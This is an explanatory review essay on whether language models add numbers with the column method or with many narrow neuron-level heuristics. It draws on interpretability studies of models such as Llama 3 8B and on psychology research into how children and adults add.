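# Whether language models add numbers with human algorithms or parallel heuristics

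## Column addition and the places to look for it in a language model

Language models are programs that continue text by predicting what comes next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well. Most models also learn to add during training, although no engineer programmed them to do so. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, have been trying for several years to work out how the models add.

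In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. The model wrote 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the column method most people learn at school. But when the researchers traced the activity inside the model as it produced the 95, they found a rough estimate of the total running alongside an exact computation of the last digit.

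To judge whether the two really differ, we need to know what the column method requires and where in a model to look for it.

### The column method

Write one number above the other and count the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let a_i and b_i be the two digits in column i, and c_i the carry that enters it from the right. Nothing enters the first column, so c_0 = 0. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give the rule for any number of addends; for two it comes to this:

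s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = floor((a_i + b_i + c_i) / 10)

Here s_i is the digit to write down, "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For 36 + 59, the units column gives 6 + 9 + 0 = 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the digit is 9, the carry is 0, and the answer is 95. With two numbers the carry never exceeds 1, since the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

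The second formula makes each carry depend on the one before it. Mostly this dependence is short. Two digits that sum to 10 or more send a carry leftward whatever arrives from the right, and two digits that sum to 8 or less never send one. Only a sum of exactly 9 leaves the question open, which happens for ten of the hundred possible digit pairs. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) sorts digit pairs into these three classes and gives an example in which the undecided ones pile up, 555 + 448:

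| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit of 1003. If the final 8 were a 4, the answer would be 999, with no carries. Changing that one digit at the far right changes every digit of the result and its length.

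Chains this complete are rare, but about a fifth of the columns in the random sums that Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) used in *AI-rithmetic* were close to the carry threshold. They call a column a "close carry" if it totals 9, one short of a carry, or 10, just enough for one.

### Writing the answer from the left

A person doing column addition fills in the answer from right to left. A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it must first write the digit that the column method finds last. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the carry from 5 + 8, but the model must write that 1 before it has written anything about the ones column.

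Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state in two lemmas that any procedure that outputs the digits of a sum from the left needs access to all the digits of both numbers from the first step, while one that outputs them from the right can work with only two digits and a carry at each step. They then trained a tiny model with 10.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on three-digit sums. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 training examples. With the answers reversed, so that 128 + 367 was written as 594, the same kind of model learned to add almost perfectly from roughly 2,500 examples.

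A later result makes it less certain that the reversed model had learned the column method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small models trained on sums of four numbers learned the leftmost digit first and the units last, whatever order they wrote the answer in. A learner acquiring the column method should master the units first, since a carry from the units can affect every other column.

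The first lemma also concerns only which digits a procedure must have access to, and a model has access to all of them because the whole question is already in its input. The lemma does not require the model to find the carries one after another from the right. The model could in principle examine all the columns at once.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Before a model can process "36 + 59 =", software splits the text into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. Each token becomes a long list of numbers at its own position in the sequence. These lists pass through a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, for example from the 36 to the equals sign. The MLP works within one position and consists of thousands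 of neurons, units that respond to certain inputs and raise or lower the scores of certain outputs. After the last layer, every token in the model's vocabulary has a score, and the program picks one token, usually the one with the highest score. This process, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. The program then adds the new token to the text and runs another pass.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced a calculation through Llama 3 8B. For a problem like 226 − 68, a few attention heads (the separate channels within attention) copied information about the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers from the middle of the model onward raised the score of the right answer, 158. One neuron in these layers activated strongly for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of number tokens in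 that range.

Model families split numbers into tokens differently. Google's Gemma 3 uses single digits and Gemini 2.5 appears to do the same, according to Bie and colleagues, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 use groups of up to three digits. Token counts suggest that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also uses groups of three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen, PaLM and the early Llama models as using single digits, and newer Llama models as using groups.

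Grouping digits into tokens complicates column addition because OpenAI's tokenizer forms the groups from the left. It splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole, so the two units digits are in tokens of different sizes. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found characteristic error patterns under left-to-right grouping that differed from those under right-to-left grouping.

Tokenization also changes the task. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens writes 578 as one token, so it has to compute all three digits in a single forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 in the first pass and can compute the 7 and the 8 in later passes. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied only models with multi-digit tokens, warn that single-digit models might yield different conclusions, because human methods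 depend on splitting a number into digits.

### Inner computation, written working and self-description

Column addition could turn up in three places in a model, and people often take evidence about one for evidence about another.

If a language model used the column method within a forward pass, some of its internal activity would represent the carry from the units, and a later layer would add that carry to the tens. These steps would not appear in any text, so researchers have to infer them from the network's internal values.

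Written working is text that the model produces before its answer. In a template from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), each column has a line with the two digits, the incoming carry, the total, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. For 36 + 59, the units line would record that 6 + 9 + carry 0 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. The carry is then a token in the text that every later forward pass can use. This removes the difficulty of writing the answer from the left, since the model can work through the columns from the right and assemble the answer at the end. The model still has to do some computation internally. On a line such as 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, some forward pass has to produce 15 rather than 14, and the same study compares the probabilities of those two outputs.

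A model's self-description comes after its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it produced that sentence in new forward passes, with 36, 59 and 95 already in the text. Those passes have some access to the internal activity at earlier positions, but the description may not draw on it. A model trained on thousands of school explanations could write a fluent account of carrying from the question alone. Because the researchers had asked for a one-word answer, the model wrote no working, and the column method appeared only in the self-description.

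### Probes, patching and ablation

To study the inner computation, researchers rely mainly on three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations (the values its components take during a forward pass). In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 more. The probes predicted each of the answer's three digits from the model's activations just before it began writing the answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, the prediction for the units digit was right less than 24% of the time at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits in one token, probes predicted all of them with high accuracy. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) sets up probes for the quantities in the column formulas, including the carry that enters a column.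 A successful probe shows that a quantity is present in the activations, but the model may not use it in any later layer.

Patching tests more directly whether a model uses a piece of information. The researcher saves an activation from one problem, inserts it into the model while it works on another, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues identified a set of neurons linked to the units digit. They saved those neurons' activity from 261 + 512 = 773 and inserted it while the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578. If the neurons control only the units digit, the output should keep the 5 and 7 of 578 and take the 3 from 773. In the successful cases, the model writes 573.

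Ablation means disabling parts of a model to see how its output changes. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) did this in a small model trained on five-digit sums. Disabling all the attention heads at one step of writing the answer caused errors mainly in one digit, which suggests that each step calculates one digit.

Setting a component's output to zero can put a network in a state that never normally occurs, so researchers often fix the output at its average value instead. Nikankin and colleagues did this to every component of Llama 3 8B outside a chosen circuit, the subset of components that performs a given task. The model retained 96% of its arithmetic performance, averaged over the four basic operations. Researchers cannot tell from ablation alone what the circuit calculates.

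### What counts as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust procedure that works for any numbers, such as the vertical addition that children learn. They contrast it with memorization, the storing of particular sums with their answers. They place heuristics between the two, and define a heuristic as a neuron that responds to a pattern in the numbers and promotes the results associated with that pattern.

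Algorithm and memorization are not cleanly separate, because the column method relies on memorized facts. Most adults recall that 6 + 9 is 15 rather than working it out. Finding stored facts in a model is therefore not evidence against an algorithm. It matters more whether the model combines those facts using a general rule.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines a heuristic by the task rather than the neuron, as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. For example, "the bigger numeral means the greater length" is a heuristic because it fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m. Under this definition, unlike the neuron-based one, a large collection of narrow rules that together gave the right answer for every sum would not be a heuristic as a whole, even if each neuron in it still looked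 like one. Sasaki and colleagues add that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in the same model.

"Algorithm" has no settled definition either. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, discusses rival formal accounts by the logicians Yiannis Moschovakis and Yuri Gurevich and proposes another. It defines an algorithm as a finite graph of steps, each labelled with an operation on data. Under this definition, one program can implement several algorithms at once. For example, a program that finds a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction also implements the version that takes remainders, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. Similarly, two networks could both satisfy the column formulas but compute 6 + 9 in quite different ways.

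Taken literally, such a definition would make every neural network an algorithm, since the full list of its internal numbers specifies what happens at each step. Seiller rejects this as uninformative and asks for a description that people can understand and that is far shorter than the program. The proportion of programs with such a description provably tends to zero as programs grow. This theorem covers programs in general, but training does not pick networks at random, so the part of a model that adds may still have a short description. The theorem does mean that a verdict of "no algorithm" depends partly on how hard researchers have looked for one.

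## How children and adults add

People add in several ways besides the column method, which does not help with a sum such as 4 + 5 because there is only one column and no carry. Psychologists who timed people adding and asked them how they did it found that people counted, recalled stored answers, split numbers into easier parts, and made rough estimates, and that the same person often used more than one of these methods. A language model that computes no carry might therefore still resemble people who add in one of these other ways.

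### Counting on from the larger number

A child who has not memorized 2 + 6 can count it out. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, described five ways to do this on an imaginary counter that can jump to a chosen number and go up by one. The counter can start at 0 and go up by both numbers, which takes eight steps for 2 + 6. It can start at the left-hand number (six steps) or the right-hand number (two). Or it can start at the smaller number (six) or the larger (two). If every step takes the same time, each method predicts its own pattern of response times. For counting on from the larger number, the prediction is

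t = a + b × min(m, n)

where m and n are the two numbers and min(m, n) is the smaller of them. The constant b is the time for one count, and a covers everything else, such as reading the problem and pressing a button. Psychologists call this the min model. It predicts that 2 + 6 takes as long as 2 + 3, and less time than 3 + 4.

Groen tested all five methods on 37 first graders in California, whose average age was about six years and ten months. Over five days the children repeatedly solved the 55 sums with totals up to 9, and Groen analyzed the correct answers from the last four days. The min model fitted 20 of the children. Counting up from zero fitted one child better, and no model adequately fitted the other 16. Averaged over the 20 children, each count took 0.34 seconds, and the model accounted for 57% of the variation in time between problems. The children solved doubles such as 3 +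 3 much faster than the model predicted. When Groen assumed that they remembered the doubles instead of counting, the variation accounted for rose to 76%, and the time per count rose to 0.41 seconds.

Groen and John Parkman made the model famous with *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972). *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) says the 1972 paper reported a slope of 410 milliseconds per count for young children.

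Groen's first graders seem to have found the method themselves, since their teachers had not taught any of the five. An earlier test with 30 first graders and totals up to 5 had also favoured the min model, but Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, cautioned that different children might use different methods. They also noted that a child who looked answers up in a mental table, scanning it at a suitable speed, could produce exactly the same times as a child who counted, so a good fit to behaviour could not show which process produced it.

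### What the averages hid

Later researchers mostly read the min model as a description of what first and second graders consistently do. Siegler overturned this reading in a 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, which he summarizes in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. He gave simple sums to kindergartners, first graders and second graders, timed them as earlier researchers had, and also asked them how they had solved each problem.

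When Siegler averaged the times over all trials, he got the familiar result that times rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported five approaches, and most children reported at least three. They said they had counted on from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They reported recalling the answer about as often (35%). On the rest, they guessed or described no method (14%), counted everything from one (8%), or split the problem into easier ones (7%).

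Children's reports of how they added are weak evidence by themselves, so Siegler grouped the solution times by the method the child had reported. On trials where children said they had counted on, the min model accounted for 86% of the variation in times, more than in any earlier study. On trials where they reported another method, it always accounted for less than 40%. The reports probably wouldn't have separated the times this well if the children had made them up.

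Average solution times can fit a single method even when a child uses two. Suppose a child recalls half of the answers in 2 seconds each and works out the other half by counting on, which takes 2 seconds plus 0.8 seconds per count. The average is then 2 seconds plus 0.4 seconds per count. The min model fits this line perfectly, but the child takes twice that long per count and doesn't count at all on half of the trials. Averaging over children can mislead in the same way. Groen saw a hint of this in 1967, when the model accounted for 57% of the variation in the pooled times of his 20 children but between 12% and 52% of the variation in each child's times.

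### Recall first, count if that fails

If children have several methods, something must determine which one they use on a given problem. Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of this in *Strategy Choices in Addition and Subtraction* (1984), and they ran it as a computer simulation. Each problem has associations of different strengths with several possible answers, some of them wrong. If nearly all the strength is on one answer, the distribution is "peaked", and if several answers share it, the distribution is "flat". The simulated child then works like this:

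1. It sets a confidence criterion (how strong an association must be before the child will say the answer) and a search limit (how many times the child will try to recall one).
2. It retrieves an answer, with a probability proportional to that answer's strength.
3. If the strength is above the criterion, it states the answer. If not, it tries again until it reaches the search limit.
4. If recall has failed by then, it represents the numbers, for example by putting up fingers. If it still does not recognize the total, it counts.

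In an example with invented numbers, a child associates 4 + 5 with 9 at a strength of 0.40, 8 at 0.25, 7 at 0.15, and 6 and 10 at 0.10 each. The child states an answer only if its strength meets a criterion of 0.30, and searches memory at most twice before counting. The first search retrieves 9 with probability 0.40. If it retrieves a weaker answer instead, which happens with probability 0.60, the second search again has a 0.40 chance of retrieving 9. Ignoring the chance of recognizing the total on the fingers, the child therefore recalls the right answer in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64% of cases and counts in the other 36%.

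A less cautious child, with a criterion of 0.20, would also accept 8. That child recalls 9 in 54% of attempts and 8 in about 34%, and resorts to counting in only 12%. A child with a criterion of 0.50 accepts no recalled answer to this problem and always counts. In Siegler's own example of an easy problem, 2 + 1, the association with 3 has a strength of 0.80, so recall would succeed 96% of the time with the first child's settings.

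In the model, children count on hard problems because recall has failed to produce a strong enough answer, not because a separate process has judged the problem to be hard. Each time a child states an answer, right or wrong, the association between that answer and the problem becomes stronger. Careful counting therefore keeps pairing the problem with the right answer until recall replaces counting. Early mistakes can also become rare with practice. In a simulation of multiplication that Siegler describes, the program gave wrong answers to 8 × 9 on eight of its first ten attempts but was right 99% of the time by the end of learning.

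The 1984 model always tried recall first. In the later version that Siegler describes, the program also chooses among methods. It records how fast and accurate each method has been, both on the particular problem and in general, and picks one with a probability proportional to its strength. This explains why kindergartners and first graders count on much more often for 9 + 1 than for 5 + 5, where many count everything from one. Counting on reduces the number of counts from ten to one for 9 + 1, but only from ten to five for 5 + 5, and young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one. Counting from one can therefore be the better choice for 5 + 5 until recall replaces both methods.

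### How children find a new method

These models choose among methods they already have. To see where a new method comes from, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count on from the larger number. They gave the children seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. They filmed the children and asked after each problem how they had solved it, to find the trial on which a child first counted on. *How Children Discover New Strategies* (1989) reports the study in full.

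In Siegler's interim report, seven of nine children discovered the method of counting up from the larger number, some in the first five sessions and others only near the end. Some realized that they had found a new, quicker method. Others did not notice, and a few said they had counted from one even though the tape recorded them counting aloud from the larger number.

Problems like 24 + 3 and 2 + 23 had the largest effect. Counting to 27 from one is laborious for a five-year-old, but counting on from 24 takes only three counts. Within two sessions of meeting such problems, the children's use of counting on rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted at all. They kept using the method when the researchers went back to ordinary sums such as 7 + 4.

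Shrager and Siegler simulated such discoveries in *SCADS* (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation, 1998). The program starts with recall and the most laborious form of counting, which for 3 + 5 means counting out three, counting out five, and then counting all eight from one. With practice, this routine takes up less of the program's limited processing capacity, which its designers call attention. The spare capacity goes to a few rules for improving the routine, such as removing steps that repeat work and preferring the order of numbers that has gone better in the past. A filter called the "goal sketch" rejects any proposed routine that would not include both numbers in the total. Without it, cutting steps could easily produce a faster routine that gave wrong answers. Through these changes to its routine, the program arrived at counting on from the larger number.

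Teaching also changes how often children use each method. Ermakova (2016), in *One or More External Representations*, tested 87 first graders around Boston and found results consistent with earlier evidence that American first graders had increasingly split numbers into tens and ones over the preceding decade.

### Adults still work out many small sums

Adults also take longer to add larger numbers, but the effect is far smaller. Groen and Parkman measured a slope of about 20 milliseconds per unit of the smaller number. Counting at that speed would mean fifty numbers a second, so they concluded that adults nearly always recall the answer and count in only about 5% of trials. If adults count at the children's speed of 410 milliseconds per unit in those trials, the average slope across all trials would be about 20 milliseconds.

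In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition* (1996), Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues asked 16 adults to solve each of the 100 single-digit sums once and describe how they had done it. Barrouillet and Thevenot report that the adults recalled more than 80% of the answers to small sums but 47% of those to sums with totals above 10, excluding doubles. For the rest, they used slower methods, such as turning 8 + 7 into 8 + 2 + 5.

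In *Give or Take*, Ayala-Cuesta, Castro and Macizo (2025) found a similar mix among Spanish-speaking adults. The table shows their figures alongside the overall recall rate from the 1996 study.

| Method | Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues | LeFevre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 62.83% | 71% |
| Counting | 23.72% | |
| Transforming the problem | 9.58% | |
| Other | 3.87% | |

This is only a loose replication, because the experiment in *Give or Take* used two-digit additions and subtractions, such as 61 + 5 and 52 − 4, and participants chose between two answers. Few participants can have memorized 61 + 5, so "recall" here presumably often meant remembering that 1 + 5 = 6 and leaving the 60 unchanged.

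Even the recall figures are open to dispute. Adults take longer to answer 4 + 3 than 1 + 2, and it is not obvious why they would if they were recalling both answers. Supporters of recall have offered several explanations. One is that larger sums appear less often in schoolbooks, so people practise them less. Another is that children make more mistakes when counting out larger sums, which leaves more wrong answers in memory to compete with the right one.

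Barrouillet and Thevenot think that adults may add small numbers by counting, too fast to notice. They analyzed how long 91 students took to add numbers from 1 to 4, sums that almost every researcher had assumed people recall from memory. Except for doubles such as 2 + 2, times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, from 676 milliseconds for 1 + 2 to 768 for 2 + 4. They suggest that practice has turned counting into a quick movement along a mental number line.

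They also cite an experiment by Michel Fayol and Thevenot in which a plus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. This made people faster at addition, except for doubles, but showing a multiplication sign early did not make them faster at multiplication. A plus sign alone cannot make someone recall that 2 + 3 = 5, but it could start a general procedure for adding. The finding suggests that people use such a procedure, but does not show that the procedure is counting.

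Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and Prado (2023) discuss a compromise in which people try to recall and calculate an answer at the same time, and use whichever result comes first. Among children learning to add, they found some problems that took less time to solve as the numbers grew, and they concluded that children begin to recall answers with the largest of these problems. The compromise would produce this pattern, since counting takes longest on the largest problems and recall can most easily finish first.

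### Longer sums in the head

Children can use the column method once numbers have two digits, but they also use many other strategies. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies among third and fifth graders solving sums such as 34 + 68. Individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did.

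Psychologists often sort these strategies by direction. A person working right to left does the column method mentally, digit by digit, while a person working left to right treats the numbers as quantities and breaks them up or rounds them. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, list several ways to do 45 + 39, including 40 + 30 + 5 + 9, 45 + 30 + 9, and 45 + 40 − 1. Only the first adds the units digits to each other, and even then the person adds 70 and 14 to get 84 rather than carrying a 1 into the tens column. The last avoids the need to carry by rounding 39 up to 40.

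Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, compared how third and fifth graders subtract in their heads in Italy, where schools teach the written column procedure in second grade. The third graders more often counted or worked from right to left, as in the column procedure. The fifth graders more often recalled answers or split the numbers, although both grades used every method. The problems were subtractions such as 34 − 18, so the proportions may not hold for addition.

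Memory limits give people a good reason to split numbers when they add in their heads. Graham Hitch's *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978) studied people adding numbers they had heard, such as 325 + 46. They worked in stages and forgot both original digits and partial results, making more errors the longer they had to remember something before using it. Someone who adds 325 + 46 from the right finds the 1 of 371 first but says it last, so they must remember it while adding the other columns. Language models that write from the left face the same mismatch between the order of calculation and the order of output. Splitting the numbers reduces this mismatch for people because they add the hundreds and tens first.

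Ding and colleagues measured how much the way a sum is broken up affects the time children take to solve it. They gave Chinese schoolchildren the same totals broken up in four ways, varying the number of additions and whether the intermediate totals were round numbers. The times are averages over the problems of each kind.

| Example, total 46 | Additions | Passes through round numbers | Average time |
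|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 19 + 6 | 2 | Yes | 3.48 s |
| 21 + 9 + 3 + 7 + 6 | 4 | Yes | 5.28 s |
| 21 + 6 + 19 | 2 | No | 6.48 s |
| 21 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 7 | 4 | No | 9.03 s |

Swapping the 19 and the 6 nearly doubled the time. Four additions that passed through round numbers took less time than two that did not, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how hard a method is. Children who did better on a test of the phonological loop, the part of working memory that holds words and sounds for a few seconds, also added faster. That fits Hitch's account, since people seem to remember partial results by repeating them silently.

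### Estimates, odd-even checks and other shortcuts

All the methods so far, except guessing, give the right total if a person carries them out correctly. Groen called any such procedure an algorithm, so counting on from the larger number is an algorithm, just as column addition is. But people also use heuristics, which can give wrong answers. Groen describes an experiment in which fourth graders filled in blanks in equations such as 2 × 3 = 3 × _. They had learned the law that makes the two sides equal, but their errors made sense only if most of them were finding the number on the left that was missing on the right and copying it.

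The best evidence that people use shortcuts in addition comes from asking them to judge a sum they are given. The sum of two whole numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and even otherwise. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford, in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong* (1984), found that adults rejected a false sum more readily when it broke this rule. Checking the rule can show that 36 + 59 = 94 is wrong without any calculation, but it can't detect the error in 36 + 59 = 93.

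People can also check a total quickly by its size. In *Cognitive Arithmetic* (1978), Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia reported that adults rejected wrong totals faster when they were far from the right one. If people always worked out the exact total and compared it digit by digit with the proposed one, distance should make little difference to their speed. Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues used this effect to set the difficulty of their problems. For 61 + 5, they classed a choice between 66 and 64 as hard and one between 66 and 62 as easy. Their wrong answers were always 2 or 4 away from the right one, so the odd-even rule could not help.

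People show a sense of size even when they aren't adding. Groen cites an experiment by Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer in which adults took longer to say which of two digits was smaller when the digits were closer in value. They seemed to compare digits the way people compare the lengths of two lines, which are also harder to tell apart when they are similar. Groen suspected that a similar effect slowed his first graders, since counting on from the larger number requires first identifying it. On sums that included a 1, the children who fitted the min model were faster when the other number was much bigger.

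Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tried to separate this sense of size from exact calculation in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999). They trained Russian-English bilinguals on sums in one language and tested them in both. Some had to choose the exact total, while others had to choose the number closest to it. Those who had learned exact totals were slower when the language changed, but those who had practised estimating did equally well in either language. This suggests that people store exact sums partly as words and estimate in a way that does not depend on language. Brain scans also supported this interpretation, as exact addition drew more on areas linked to language in the left frontal lobe and estimation drew more on the parietal lobes of both hemispheres.

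The division is probably not that clear-cut. Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues cite a later imaging study by Martin Monti and colleagues, in which people judged whether two algebraic statements were equivalent. The task required exact reasoning about symbols, but it engaged parietal areas rather than the usual language areas.

These experiments mostly had people choose or reject proposed totals, so they give little reason to think that anyone produces an exact answer by combining a rough estimate with knowledge of whether the total is odd or even. Someone using that method who felt that 36 + 59 lay between 90 and 100, and knew that it had to be odd, would narrow the answer to five candidates: 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99.

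## The view that models add with many narrow heuristics

A third rule, that the total is a multiple of 5, would leave only 95 among the five candidates for 36 + 59. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do something close to this, with hundreds of rules at once. In their account, a model adds with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a stored list of sums. Each heuristic neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they usually make it the highest.

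### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models without training them further on arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B (2023) and GPT-J (2021). Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=". Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to fit into one token, so it could be at most about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the older two.

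They first used patching to find the circuit. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output from a random other problem, such as 21 + 17. Then they measured how far the model's prediction moved from 158 towards 38:

E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

P is a probability before the swap, and P* is the probability after it. If the swap raised the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowered the probability of 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect would be (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. The circuit includes the components with a large average effect.

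In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them, one for each number and one for the operator, were also used for the other operations. Neurons in the first MLP layer responded to features of single numbers, such as being above 100 or ending in 8.

The 96% reported for this circuit is its "faithfulness", not the share of problems it answered correctly. Faithfulness compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, scaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every component fixed at its average gets 0. A circuit with 96% faithfulness could still rank a wrong number first on some problems.

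To find where the answer appeared, the researchers then trained a classifier at each layer and position to pick it out of 1,000 possibilities. This succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward, so they concluded that the MLP layers from there on were producing the answer. They patched the neurons in these layers one at a time and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

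### How the neurons vote

A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it activates on a given problem. Its output weights form a fixed vector, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the information at that position. With activations a and output vectors v, the output of the whole layer is a sum:

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + …

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, which showed what the neuron responds to. They also converted its output vector into scores for the number tokens to find out which answers it makes more likely. The table shows some of the neurons they found in Llama 3 8B.

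| Type of heuristic | Example of a pattern | Operation | Numbers the neuron favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Result between 240 and 270 | Addition | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | Result divisible by 13 | Multiplication | 585, 936, 546 |
| Digit pattern | Result has 6 as its tens digit | Addition | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction | 0 |

A fifth type, defined only for division, favours a few unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. Range, remainder and digit rules can also apply to one of the two input numbers instead of the result. Neurons that apply rules to an input number often supply features for later layers rather than favouring sensible answers themselves.

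The problem 226 − 68 shows how weak rules can combine to give an exact answer. One real neuron, at layer 24, promotes results between 150 and 180. If two hypothetical neurons promoted results with a tens digit of 5 and results ending in 8, and each of the three gave one point to every number that fits its rule, only the correct answer, 158, would get three points.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit 5 | Ends in 8 | Points |
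|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 294 (the sum) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, far more neurons contribute, and by different amounts, so 158 can still get the highest score even if some of them don't activate.

Each rule covers many problems, so the rules are not a lookup table. For example, more than 4,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300 have a result between 150 and 180. The process also does not resemble the column method, since the model adds the rules' contributions together and no column depends on a carry from another. Nikankin and colleagues still regard each rule as something the model has memorized.

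### Removing the heuristics

The researchers identified the types of heuristic by eye, then used a program to sort the neurons. If a heuristic covers 5,000 problems, for example, the program takes the 5,000 problems to which a neuron contributes most. If the heuristic covers at least 60% of them, the program gives the neuron that label. A neuron can have several labels. The researchers labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B this way.

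A label describes what a neuron responds to, but the model might not depend on that response. To test whether it does, researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label and gave the model 100 problems that fitted the label's rule and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously solved. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others.

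Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solved most of the problems, even if these neurons do the arithmetic. Many neurons follow their rule only loosely, so a neuron that responds to even first numbers may not activate on some problems where the first number is even. Every problem also fits several rules, so the other neurons still support the right answer.

Their second test dealt with this overlap by starting from a single problem. They worked out which rules the problem fitted and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. This is better evidence for the bag of heuristics than the first test, because they could predict from the labels alone which neurons a particular problem would need.

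They had less success in explaining wrong answers. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong, and expected the failures to have too few matching neurons, but on average the failures had more. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the failures, so the researchers concluded that the neurons had promoted the right answer too weakly, not that the model had too few rules. This is close to restating that the model gave a different answer, and it does not explain why the support was weak on those problems.

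Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. They found 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B whose removal cut accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then ranked these neurons by how informative each one was about a given digit of the result. To change 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, they switched off the top 50 neurons for a final 6 and set the top 50 for a final 7 to their usual activation level on sums ending in 7.

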